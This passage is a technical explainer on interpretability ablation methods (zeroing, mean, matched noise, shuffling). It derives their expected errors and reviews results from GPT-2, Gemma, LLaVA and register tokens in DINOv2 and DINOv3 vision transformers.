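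Conditional replacement is much less useful inside a network, because the activations in a layer nearly determine one another. A new value drawn to fit all the others would be close to the original, so the ablation would remove almost nothing. The problem is even clearer for a register, because in the intact network the image fully determines its value at each layer.

One compromise is to use donors that resemble the host in some respects. In the two-name task, donor prompts that differed only in their names did about half as much damage on average as random prompts (0.0296 against 0.0559). But these donors also preserve some of the host's information, so the damage may be smaller partly because less is deleted, as well as because there is less spoofing.

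## Why the replacements can give different answers

If the next step in a network is linear, a short calculation gives the exact error that zeroing, mean-substitution, matched noise and shuffling each cause. A nonlinear step can change how the four rank by error, and a replacement can then degrade the output even when later layers use none of the information in the original activation.

### The error in a linear readout

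Suppose a later unit multiplies each dimension of the activation by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its readout is

w·h(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + …

A researcher writes in a value A, which is independent of the image and has mean m and covariance matrix C. Because h(x) = μ + δ(x), the readout changes by

w·(A − h(x)) = w·(A − m) + w·(m − μ) − w·δ(x)

The first term is the random variation in the replacement, the second is a fixed offset, and the third is the lost content. The first and third terms average to zero and are independent of each other, so the cross terms disappear when we square the sum and take the average:

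E[(w·(A − h(x)))²] = wᵀΣw + (w·(m − μ))² + wᵀCw

Here wᵀΣw is the variance of the intact readout across images. Each replacement has its own m and C. With D = diag(Σ), the matrix that keeps the variances and sets the covariances to zero, the results are:

| Replacement | m | C | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | wᵀΣw + (w·μ)² |
| Mean | μ | 0 | wᵀΣw |
| Matched noise | μ | D | wᵀ(Σ + D)w |
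| Shuffling | μ | Σ | 2wᵀΣw |

Every row includes wᵀΣw, the effect of losing the content. Li and Janson call this effect deletion and anything added to it spoofing. Mean-substitution adds nothing, while noise and shuffling add the variance of the false signal they put in. Only zeroing adds a term that depends on the mean, which is unrelated to the content.

For example, suppose a one-dimensional activation is 4 for half the images and 6 for the rest, and the later unit receives it with a weight of 1. Zeroing gives squared errors of 16 and 36, which average 26. The mean, 5, is always off by 1, so its squared error is 1. A shuffled value is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its squared error averages 2. Matched noise also averages 2. Losing the content accounts for only 1 of the 26 points of error from zeroing, and the other 25 come from removing the constant 5.

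Shuffling always gives twice the error of the mean here, so a larger drop under shuffling doesn't by itself show that the content matters more than the mean-substitution result suggested. Shuffling also does more damage than zeroing when (w·μ)² is smaller than wᵀΣw. For example, if a unit outputs +3 or −3 equally often, zeroing it gives an error of 9 and shuffling it gives 18.

Noise and shuffling give the same error in one dimension, but they can differ in several because matched noise ignores correlations. Take two dimensions with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The error depends on which combination of them the later unit reads:

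| Combination | Mean | Matched noise | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| (h₁ − h₂)/√2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Noise causes less error than shuffling if the later unit uses the sum, but more than five times as much if it uses the difference. If the correlation were exactly 1, the difference would be the same for every image, so the mean and shuffling would give no error, while noise would give an error of 1.

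### Several activations at once

Zeroing gets worse faster than the other replacements when a researcher overwrites several activations together. Suppose each of four registers outputs 5 ± 1, with independent variation, and a later unit adds the four outputs. The variances add up to 4, but the offsets add up to 20 before squaring:

- Zero: 20² + 4 = 404
- Mean: 4
- Matched noise or shuffling: 8

Zeroing gives 26 times the error of mean-substitution with one register and 101 times with four. The offsets can also cancel if the later unit adds some registers and subtracts others. Zeroing all the registers can therefore do much more or much less damage than the single-register results suggest.

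### When the readout is curved

Now suppose the activation is +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest, and the later unit uses only its square. The square is always 1, so the later unit gets no information about the image. The mean is 0, so zeroing and mean-substitution both change the square from 1 to 0, a squared error of 1. The square of matched noise averages 1 but has a variance of 2, so the expected squared error is 2. Shuffling gives an error of 0 because every donor's square is 1.

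A researcher who used only the mean and matched noise would conclude that the later unit depends on the content. The agreement between the two controls would look like confirmation, but both would give the wrong answer because neither reproduces the two values the replaced unit actually takes.

Whether a curved readout causes this problem depends on how much it bends over the activation's usual range. The square of 5 ± 1 is 16 or 36, and over that range a square is close to a straight line:

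| Activation and readout | Zero | Mean | Matched noise | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ± 1, read linearly | 26 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 ± 1, squared | 776 | 101 | 202 | 200 |
| ±1, squared | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the middle row, noise and shuffling give almost exactly twice the error of the mean, as the linear formula predicts. The extra 1 in the mean's error comes from the curve: the average of 16 and 36 is 26, but the square of the average activation is 25, so substituting the mean makes the readout slightly too low on average. Shuffling can't cause this shift when the readout depends on this activation alone, because it keeps the same set of values and only changes which image gets which value.

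### What the score counts

The formula measures how much the output changes, so it can rank the replacements differently from a test of task performance.

Suppose the right output is 5 for every image, and the ±1 is the network's error. The intact network has a squared error of 1. Zeroing raises it to 25 and mean-substitution lowers it to 0, while noise and shuffling leave it at 1. Shuffling changes many individual outputs, but it doesn't raise the average error because it replaces one irrelevant variation with another.

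Accuracy complicates matters further, because an error counts only if it changes the answer. In an invented network, one unit outputs 4 or 6 regardless of the animal, and another outputs +1.5 for a dog and −1.5 for a cat. The network answers "dog" if the sum is above 5. These are the results of replacing the first unit's output:

| Replacement | Squared error in the sum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
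| Zero | 26 | 50% |
| Mean | 1 | 100% |
| Matched noise | 2 | 93.3% |
| Shuffling | 2 | 100% |

Noise and shuffling cause the same squared error, but only noise lowers accuracy. A shuffled value is never more than 1 away from the mean, while a Gaussian sample falls more than 1.5 away in the harmful direction 6.7% of the time, which is far enough to change the answer. A small drop in accuracy that occurs only under noise may therefore come from these rare extreme values.

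### Reading a pattern of results

No single replacement can separate all these causes, but the pattern across them narrows the possibilities. Five patterns are especially useful:

| Pattern | Likely reading | Another possibility | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only zero does damage | The later layers need the constant part but not the content | The content matters, but other parts of the network can supply it or the score misses the loss | Use a more sensitive score or a task that needs different information |
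| Zero and the mean do damage, but shuffling does not | The later layers need a realistic activation, from any image | The shuffle left some of the content in place | Give every image the same real activation, and repeat with several donors |
| Shuffling does damage, but the mean does not | A false signal misleads the later layers, which can manage without the true one | The mean does damage too small to detect | Check whether the wrong answers match the donors' labels |
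| Only noise does damage | The later layers need the usual correlations or range of values | A few extreme samples cause the whole drop | Use noise with the full covariance |
| All four do damage | The later layers need the content | Each replacement does harm of its own | Search for the constant that does the least damage |

Giving every image the same real activation is a useful test when shuffling looks harmless. A constant can't carry information about the host, so the test rules out an accidental match between hosts and donors. For the activation that is always +1 or −1, using +1 for every image leaves its square unchanged. Several donors are necessary because one real activation may work much better than another.

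When shuffling does damage and the mean doesn't, the wrong answers can help explain why. If the network uses the donor's signal to classify the host, it will often output the donor's label. With 1,000 equally common classes, a wrong answer would match an unrelated donor's label only about 0.1% of the time by chance, so a much higher rate would be direct evidence of spoofing. If the rate stays near chance, the foreign activation probably disrupts the later layers without making them detect the donor's object.

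When noise is the only replacement that does damage, noise that matches the activations' full covariance can test whether broken correlations were responsible, because it preserves those correlations. If this noise is harmless, the broken correlations probably caused the damage. If it does as much damage as the original noise, a more likely cause is the Gaussian shape, which lacks the clusters and limits of real activations.

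When zero, mean, matched-noise and shuffled replacements all damage performance, finding the constant that does the least damage can show how much of it is avoidable. If some constant restores performance, the later layers didn't need the content for that task. If the search finds none, the content probably matters, but the search may have missed a good constant, or the later layers may need some kind of variation.

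The number of test images also affects the pattern. If the smallest drop a test can detect is 1.5 points, a true drop of 1 point under the mean and 2 under shuffling will look like damage from shuffling alone. A linear readout gives this 1:2 ratio, so the formula would be enough to explain the apparent disagreement. More test images would reveal the smaller drop. The second and third patterns are surprising only if they persist when the test is precise enough to rule out this explanation.

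### Measured gaps in GPT-2

Li and Janson's test of GPT-2 Small on the two-name task makes it possible to compare the formula with a real network. They ablated each of its 156 attention heads and MLPs in turn. For each one they compared the gap under the optimal constant, the one that does the least damage, with the gap under every other replacement. They also ranked the components by damage and compared each ranking with the one they got by taking activations from the same prompt with different names:

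| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with the changed-names ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Activation from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over prompts with changed names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Same prompt with changed names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for at least 89% of the damage from zeroing, 82% of the damage from substituting activations from random prompts, and 67% of the damage from substituting the mean. These figures are minimums because even the optimal constant may cause some spoofing.

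If the later layers were linear and the loss were a squared error, the mean would be the best constant, and the shares would be 100% for the mean and 50% for random prompts. The measured median shares, 33.0% and 17.7%, are in nearly the same proportion, but both are about a third of what the formula predicts. Dividing one median by the other isn't strictly valid, because they may belong to different components. On average, random prompts did only 1.4 times as much damage as the mean. The linear formula therefore gives a rough idea of why random prompts do more damage than the mean, but it fails to predict how much damage the mean does.

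Zeroing did the most harm even though Li and Janson left the padding token at the start of each prompt unchanged. Attention heads may attend to that token when no other token gives a strong signal, so zeroing it too might have widened the gap between zeroing and the other replacements.

Researchers often use ablation to decide which components to study, so the ranking of components matters as much as the size of the gaps. If zeroing doubled every component's damage, the ranking would still be right. But zeroing often ranks components differently from the changed-names test, with a rank correlation of 0.590. The rankings from the mean and from random prompts match that test's ranking about equally well, although the two replacements do different amounts of damage.

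The changed-names ranking is an imperfect standard because the replacement still contains some information about the original prompt. But Li and Janson think it is perhaps the best of the earlier measures of deletion when a suitable prompt exists.

Two replacements can also agree on most components of a network and still disagree strongly about a few influential ones. For the median component, the optimal gap was 88.9% of the changed-names gap. Yet the average optimal gap was 0.0035, while the average changed-names gap was 0.0296, more than eight times as large. At least half the components had a ratio of 88.9% or more, so the others must account for nearly all of the difference between the averages.

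Li and Janson consider removing the disagreement by training the network with dropout, so that zero comes to mean "no information". Zeroing would then measure deletion accurately. But the training would also change the network under study and reward it for spreading the same computation over many components, which would make it harder to separate into parts.

### When the choice changes which head matters

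In one small, informal experiment, zeroing and mean-substitution pointed to different attention heads. The experiment looked for the head behind a sparse-autoencoder feature in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, far more than zeroing any other reported head, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. Head 2 produced the largest change under mean-substitution, a 14% rise, but had almost no effect when zeroed.

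These results fit the first pattern in the table, in which the constant part of the output matters but the content doesn't. Head 3's average output may have helped keep the feature active without indicating when a word was repeated. But the experiment didn't test resampling, and replacing the output with its mean could also have a small effect if several heads carry the same information.

Zeroing head 6 and replacing its output with the mean both reduced the activity of a different feature, which seemed to respond to parallel phrasing, by about 30%. The choice of replacement can therefore decide the result for one feature but make little difference to another in the same layer.

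### A case of close agreement

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found much less disagreement when it repeated its main experiments with means instead of zeros. It studied circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. For each example, it selected the 10% of parts with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit was the set of parts selected in at least half of that task's examples. It then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on the circuit's own task and on the other five, giving 180 results for each kind of circuit.

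The circuits consisted of either whole attention heads and MLPs or single neurons within the MLPs. Two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP, produced different circuits. The comparison uses two measures besides the raw drop in accuracy. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the circuit than from ablating a random set of the same size and makeup, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's.

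| Circuit | Correlation between drops | Necessity, zero / mean | Specificity gap, zero / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.97 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 pp |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.97 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 pp |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.86 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 pp |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 pp |

A high correlation alone wouldn't show that the replacements did equal damage, since it would stay high even if zeros always did twice as much. The necessity figures are stronger evidence of similar damage because their averages are also close. The main conclusion held under both replacements too: ablating circuits of heads and MLPs did little more damage to their own task than to others, while ablating circuits of neurons did much more.

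The replacements may have agreed partly because the ablations were so large. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG selection for a single example contained on average 20 to 24 of the 26 MLPs, depending on the task. Removing the content of nearly every MLP would probably ruin a model's answers no matter which replacement was used. Li and Janson ablated one component at a time, which leaves much more room for the replacements to give different results.

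The necessity measure also cancels some of the harm specific to zeros, because the random set is also zeroed and any such harm to both sets drops out of the difference. A random set of this kind is a useful addition to the other controls, though it can't correct for harm that zeros do only to the chosen circuit.

Switching from zeros to means did change some individual results. With EAP-IG, the specificity gap for neurons in Llama-3.2-3B rose from 19.9 to 32.2 percentage points. With RelP, the necessity of neurons in the instruction-tuned version fell from 0.49 to 0.36. Neither change overturns the conclusion, but the two replacements give noticeably different estimates for each of these models.

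### When a larger difference is the aim

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compared replacements for a different purpose. They wanted to stop vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from describing things that aren't there. Their method runs the model with the image's features and again with those features replaced. For each possible next word, it calculates

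log P(word, with the image) − log P(word, without the image)

A small difference suggests that the word comes from habits of language and not from the image, so the method makes that word less likely. Zhao and colleagues tried four replacements with the model LLaVA-1.5 on part of MMHal-Bench, a test in which a language model grades the answers. Higher scores are better:

| Replacement for the image features | Score |
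|---|---|
| Zeros | 3.55 |
| A learned "no image" vector | 3.48 |
| The same image's features in shuffled order | 3.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.15 |

These scores measure how well the method works with each replacement, not how much damage the replacement does or how much the model depends on the image. Exaggerating the difference between the two runs could even help the method, but it would be an error in a test of importance. The high score for zeros is therefore not evidence that zeroing fairly measures what a component contributes.

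Two of the replacements also differ from the controls with similar names. The shuffle rearranged features within each image, not between images, so it changed their positions but kept much of the information about what the image showed. The noise had the same variance as the real features but a mean of zero, so it also discarded their average.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the shuffle and the noise did worse because partial information still lets the model draw on the image, which reduces the contrast. This is plausible for the shuffle, but it doesn't explain why the noise did worse, since the noise replaced the features completely and so contained nothing about the image. The model may instead have treated the random features as signs of objects, which would be a form of spoofing.

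The learned vector is the closest of the four to an optimal constant, although Zhao and colleagues trained it on 100 images to represent the absence of an image, not to minimise damage. They take its similar score as a sign that zeros don't work merely by pushing the model into an abnormal state. The evidence is limited because the full benchmark has only 96 questions and one automated judge, so a difference of 0.07 could easily be chance. Two replacements can also give similar scores while affecting the model in different ways.

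## The three controls applied to register tokens in DINO models

Zeroing the registers of a DINO model does serious damage, and Parodi and colleagues tested why by replacing them instead with their mean, matched noise or shuffled values. None of these replacements did serious damage, which usually means that later layers depend on the constant part of an activation but not on the information specific to each input. How well that interpretation holds here depends on what registers do in these models and what each test could have detected.

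### From outlier patches to registers

Darcet and colleagues added registers because large vision transformers were storing information about the whole image in redundant patches. The registers must be present during training, so this method doesn't work on a model that has already been trained. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced these outlier patches to their source and found a way to add a register after training.

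In a version of CLIP, the outliers appear after the MLP in layer 6. Jiang and colleagues found that fewer than ten of that MLP's units, which they call register neurons, had consistently high activations on the outlier patches. To create a register, they append a token that starts as a vector of zeros. They copy each register neuron's highest activation into the new token's position and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier then forms in the new token instead of in an image patch.

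They compared this method with ordinary training on the large DINOv2 model. A higher score is better for classification and segmentation, and a lower one for depth:

| Large DINOv2 | ImageNet classification | ADE20k segmentation | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 |
| Trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 |
| Untrained register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 |

The untrained register did about as well as the trained ones, which shows that a register's starting vector needs no training. The new token starts empty, but by the last layer, a linear probe on it could classify ImageNet images with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for a trained register and 73.3% for a patch from the middle of the image. To find out whether the rest of the network uses what the register later contains, a researcher has to overwrite it during the computation.

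When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving the outliers to a new token, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. They conclude that the network needs the outliers either in some token or as a bias in attention. If a fixed bias is enough, like the learned key and value that Sun and colleagues added to GPT-2, the outliers don't need to carry image-specific content.

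Darcet and colleagues found the outliers in large models. Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, also found them in DeiT-III Small. Adding registers to that model removed only some of the outliers and improved performance modestly.

### Models and tasks

Parodi and colleagues compared DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four. They tested each in a small version with 21 million parameters and a base version with 86 million. Both versions have 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP. All three models learn from images without labels, and DINOv3's training adds Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier snapshot of the model.

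Mean-substitution overwrote the registers after every block, so each attention layer received the same four register keys and values for every image. The registers acted as fixed biases, and the patches couldn't use them to exchange information.

The study used four tasks:

- Classification: a linear probe reads the [CLS] token. Parodi and colleagues trained it on 40,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 10,000.
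- Retrieval: the [CLS] token of one altered copy of an image has to be closest to that of another copy of the same image, out of 2,000 images. The alterations include cropping, flipping and changing the colours.
- Correspondence: each patch in one altered copy has to match the right patch in another copy, to within one patch. A second test, SPair-71k, uses 12,234 pairs of real photographs.
- Segmentation: a linear probe assigns each patch to one of 21 classes in Pascal VOC photographs. For each class, the score divides the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap by the area that either covers, and then averages over the classes.

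The classification probe was trained on only 40 images per class, which helps explain why its accuracy is lower than Jiang and colleagues obtained with a larger model.

### The scores

For the small models, the results were:

| Registers | DINOv2: classification | DINOv2: correspondence | DINOv2: segmentation | DINOv3: classification | DINOv3: correspondence | DINOv3: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
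| Intact | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Shuffled | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

Zeroing did more damage in DINOv3 than in DINOv2 on every task in the table. It lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 34.8 to 38.3 pp (95% confidence interval). None of the controls changed any score by more than 0.6 pp.

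With 10,000 test images, an accuracy between 60% and 70% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The small changes in classification, including the apparent improvement from shuffling in DINOv2, could therefore be due to chance. A test of this size would have revealed a loss close to the one that zeroing caused.

The base models gave nearly the same pattern:

| Registers | DINOv2: classification | DINOv2: correspondence | DINOv2: segmentation | DINOv3: classification | DINOv3: correspondence | DINOv3: segmentation |
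|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 74.5 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| Zeros | 55.2 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 36.8 | 61.3 | 59.6 |
| Mean | 74.5 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 83.3 |
| Matched noise | 74.3 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 76.5 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled | 74.7 | 70.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 83.4 |

In correspondence, all 12 scores under the controls are below the intact score, by 0.1 to 0.8 pp, whereas in classification and segmentation the controls raised scores more often than they lowered them. The 12 comparisons aren't independent, since they share images and models, and Parodi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Still, the consistent direction suggests that the content of the registers may help slightly with matching patches.

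Losing content explains little, if any, of the damage from zeroing. The least damaging total ablation sets an upper limit on the harm from losing content. For correspondence in the base DINOv2 with registers, that ablation is shuffling, which lowered the score by 0.7 pp, while zeroing lowered it by 7.9 pp. Losing content can therefore explain at most about a tenth of the damage from zeroing, apart from sampling error. In the small DINOv3, the share is below 1%. Parodi and colleagues report changes of no more than 0.4 pp on any task in the base DINOv3, but their scores include a 0.6 pp drop in correspondence.

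Zeroing four randomly chosen patch tokens instead of the registers lowered classification accuracy by at most 1.0 pp in the small models and 2.3 pp in the base models, so inserting four zero vectors does not by itself cause a large loss. But this comparison is lenient, because the [CLS] token in the small DINOv3 gives 29.1% of its last-layer attention to the four registers, which leaves at most about 1.4% for four average patches out of 196.

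### How far the patches moved

A replacement that left the network's features unchanged would preserve every score without testing anything. Parodi and colleagues therefore compared each final patch vector with the one from the intact network, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. These are the results for the small models, with the approximate angles that correspond to them:

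| Registers | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.605 (53°) | 0.584 (54°) |
| Mean | 0.959 (16°) | 0.999 (3°) |
| Matched noise | 0.955 (17°) | 0.998 (4°) |
| Shuffled | 0.952 (18°) | 0.998 (4°) |

In DINOv2, the controls clearly changed the patch features without much harm to task performance. In DINOv3, they barely changed the patch features. Segmentation and correspondence depend only on those features, so their scores were unlikely to change much. The DINOv3 result is therefore weak evidence that the tasks can tolerate altered features, but better evidence that image-specific content in the registers hardly affects the final patch features.

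The three controls may have been almost the same test, because all three keep the mean. If a register varies little around its mean in the directions that attention uses, then the mean, matched noise and another image's register are nearly the same vector, and agreement among the three controls adds little to the result from one. Parodi and colleagues don't report how much the registers vary compared with the size of their means, which would show whether this happened.

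Cosine similarity can also hide differences. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, examined the longest register vector in the largest DINOv2 model. Its average cosine similarity between different images was 0.9989, but a few extreme entries dominated the calculation, so the smaller entries could still differ from image to image. Layer normalisation scales the extreme entries down before the vector enters attention.

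The final patches of the small DINOv3 may not have such entries, and the drop to 0.584 under zeroing shows that the measure responds to large changes. The similarity between unrelated patches would be a useful baseline. If it were 0.99, then 0.998 would indicate a larger change than it appears to. The measure also leaves out the [CLS] token, the only token that the classification probe uses.

### Changes in attention

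Parodi and colleagues made a second comparison, of how tokens distributed their attention. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions. With natural logarithms, its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the two distributions don't overlap at all. Parodi and colleagues calculated it for every layer and head on 1,000 images, and averaged over heads and images. In the last layer they found:

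| Model | Registers zeroed | Registers set to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Small DINOv2 with registers | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| Small DINOv3 | 0.177 | 0.001 |
| Base DINOv2 with registers | 0.232 | 0.009 |
| Base DINOv3 | 0.183 | 0.002 |

The ratio for the small DINOv3 is 177 if calculated from these rounded numbers, but Parodi and colleagues report 253 in the workshop supplement. A value that rounds to 0.001 can lie between 0.0005 and 0.0015, so either ratio is possible. Zeroing changed attention far more than replacing with the mean did in all four models, so the exact ratio matters little.

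The divergence is zero in the first layer, which receives the same input in every condition, and grows through the later layers. Parodi and colleagues interpret this growth as disruption cascading from layer to layer. But they zero the registers again after every block, and DINOv3's later layers attend more to the registers than its early ones do, so the divergence could grow even if no disruption carried over. Zeroing the registers after a single block and measuring the divergence in later layers would show how much of the disruption carries over.

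The paper reports the divergence only for zeros and the mean. Noise and shuffled replacements vary between images, so they might disturb attention more than the mean does without affecting the scores.

### A smaller difference than the linear formula predicts

For a linear readout, shuffling should cause twice the squared error of mean-substitution. The patch similarities allow a rough check, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is

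‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

In the small DINOv2 with registers, 1 − cos θ is 0.041 for the mean, 0.045 for matched noise and 0.048 for shuffling. Shuffling therefore moved the patches only 1.17 times as far as the mean did in squared distance, and noise moved them 1.10 times as far. For DINOv3, the cosines are too close to 1 to compare after rounding.

One likely reason is that Parodi and colleagues shuffled the registers independently at each layer. As an illustration, suppose the content of a register contributes the same amount to a patch in each of 12 layers, with a variance of 1. Mean-substitution removes all 12 contributions. They add up before squaring, so the expected squared error is 12² = 144. Shuffling removes them too and puts in contributions from 12 unrelated donors, whose variances add up to only 12:

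144 + 12 = 156

The ratio of shuffling error to mean-substitution error is 156/144, or 1.08. If the register's own contributions were unrelated from layer to layer, mean-substitution would give an error of 12 and shuffling 24, for a ratio of 2. The measured ratio of 1.17 is between these values and closer to 1.08. Matched noise would behave like shuffling if the draws at different layers are independent.

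A nonlinear network could also produce a low ratio if all three replacements shift the patches by a similar fixed amount, because that shift adds to every error and brings the ratio closer to 1. Taking all of a host's registers from one donor would help separate the explanations. In the linear example, the donor's contributions would also add up to 144, and the ratio would return to 2.

### An earlier reading of the same results

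Before this study, Parodi's blog post *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers* gave a more confident account of what registers do, based on the zeroing results. It described a double dissociation in models with registers. Zeroing [CLS] harmed classification but spared the tasks that use patches, while zeroing the registers harmed everything. Parodi called registers "load-bearing" and advised people who use DINO features to include registers.

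Parodi's post already included one of the controls, mean-substitution, which left classification accuracy almost unchanged. Parodi concluded that the image-specific content was "irrelevant" and that registers served as a scaffold for attention. One control on one task was weak evidence for so broad a claim. The later study added noise and shuffling controls and also tested correspondence and segmentation, and the claim held up on those tasks. Parodi's blog now lists a post dated March 4, 2026, titled *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Function in Vision Transformers*, so by then the emphasis had moved from the registers to the ablation method.

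The post describes zeroing the registers at the final layer. Zeroing only the final output could not have changed the classification score, because no later attention layer would use the registers. The study reports the same scores but describes overwriting the registers after every block, so the post's description is probably incomplete.

The controls weakened the post's account of individual registers more than its other claims. In DINOv2, zeroing the second register alone lowered classification accuracy by 4.9 percentage points (pp), while zeroing any other single register lowered it by less than 0.2 pp. The separate drops added up to 5.2 pp, but zeroing all four registers together lowered accuracy by 18.9 pp. In DINOv3, the separate drops added up to 7.0 pp and the joint drop was 36.6 pp. Parodi took the larger joint drops as confirmation that the registers work as a coordinated system.

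Zeroing can produce the same pattern without any coordination, because it removes a constant offset from each register. The missing offsets add up, and a later unit may still work with one missing but not with four. The later study therefore treats the single-register results as descriptions of what registers contain. It doesn't report replacing a single register with its mean, which would show whether the second register's 4.9 pp comes from content.

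The registers contain information about the image. In DINOv2, linear probes on three of the four registers reached accuracies of 61% to 64%, nearly as high as the 67.3% from the [CLS] token. But replacing all the registers with their means only lowered the [CLS] probe's accuracy to 67.0%. The [CLS] token must be able to get its class information elsewhere, presumably from the patches, so a successful probe on a register doesn't show that the network uses that information.

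In DINOv3, the first register received 21.1% of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer, more than any other register, but a probe on it had an accuracy of only 3.0%, compared with 50.1% for the third register. This comparison is slightly unfair because the last attention layer uses the registers' values from one block earlier, where the accuracies were 10.7% and 28.9%. Even there, the first register had much less class information than the third, as one would expect if it mainly supplied a constant.

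The post and the study contradict each other about the second register in DINOv2. Its accuracy in the post is low compared with the other three registers, but Parodi and colleagues describe it in the study as the register with the most decodable class information. They connect this with the large change in attention when they zeroed it. If the post is right, that connection doesn't hold for DINOv2. They present the analysis as exploratory, and their main result doesn't depend on it.

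Parodi and colleagues also report that classification depends on registers only in the last two layers, although attention to the registers builds up much earlier. But the intact models could hardly classify images before those layers. According to the post, probe accuracies through layer 8 were below 6% in DINOv2 with registers and below 14% in DINOv3. Zeroing the registers could not have caused a large drop from such low accuracies, so the lack of one doesn't show that earlier layers can do without registers.

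### What the [CLS] tests can show

Parodi and colleagues contrast the registers with the [CLS] token, where mean-substitution lowered classification accuracy to 0.1%, and conclude that the network is insensitive only to replacing the registers. But that drop was inevitable, because the probe's input is the overwritten [CLS] token.

Registers can affect the scores only through attention. A test of whether the controls can detect content that matters should therefore use a token that also acts through attention. The [CLS] token would be suitable if the researcher measured segmentation or correspondence, which read only the patches. Parodi and colleagues made that measurement with zeros but not with the mean, noise or shuffling. These are the changes in pp after they zeroed [CLS]:

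| Model | Correspondence | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Small DINOv2, no registers | −15.9 | −37.1 |
| Small DINOv2 with registers | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Small DINOv3 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Base DINOv2, no registers | −14.0 | −25.9 |
| Base DINOv2 with registers | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Base DINOv3 | +2.4 | −0.6 |

Real photographs gave a similar result. On SPair-71k, zeroing [CLS] lowered the small DINOv2's score by 22.9 percentage points without registers and only 0.5 with them. Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers make the patches less dependent on [CLS] by taking over the global computation that [CLS] would otherwise do.

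The evidence strongly supports the claim that models with registers tolerate a zeroed [CLS] token much better than models without them. The explanation is less secure, because it rests on zero-ablation, which the same study finds misleading for registers. According to Parodi's post, [CLS] receives 20% to 36% of the patches' attention in DINOv2 without registers. Zeroing it could disrupt the patches by removing a constant key and value, even if they use no image-specific information from it. Registers might then reduce the disruption just by receiving spare attention that would otherwise go to [CLS].

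Lappe and Giese argue that [CLS] can behave like a register in models without registers, which makes this alternative more plausible. Mean-substituting [CLS] in the small DINOv2 without registers would help test it. If segmentation fell sharply, the patches would probably depend on the content of [CLS], and the experiment would also show that mean-substitution can detect when patches use a token's content through attention. If segmentation changed little, the 37.1 pp drop would be another case of damage caused by the zeros.

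The study's other structural finding doesn't involve replacements. It concerns effective rank, which measures roughly how many independent directions the patch vectors of an image occupy. To calculate it, Parodi and colleagues take the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the matrix of similarities between patches, scale them to add up to 1, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If k directions are equally important and the others contribute nothing, the result is k. In the last layer of the small models, the median was 13.5 for DINOv2 without registers, 8.7 with them and 4.0 for DINOv3. For the base models, the medians were 20.1, 13.9 and 6.6.

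Parodi and colleagues describe this as registers compressing the patches. But in the middle of the network, at layer 6 of the small DINOv2, the effective rank was higher with registers (41.7) than without (32.3). DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in patch size, position encoding and training method, so its lower rank may have little to do with registers.

### Larger models

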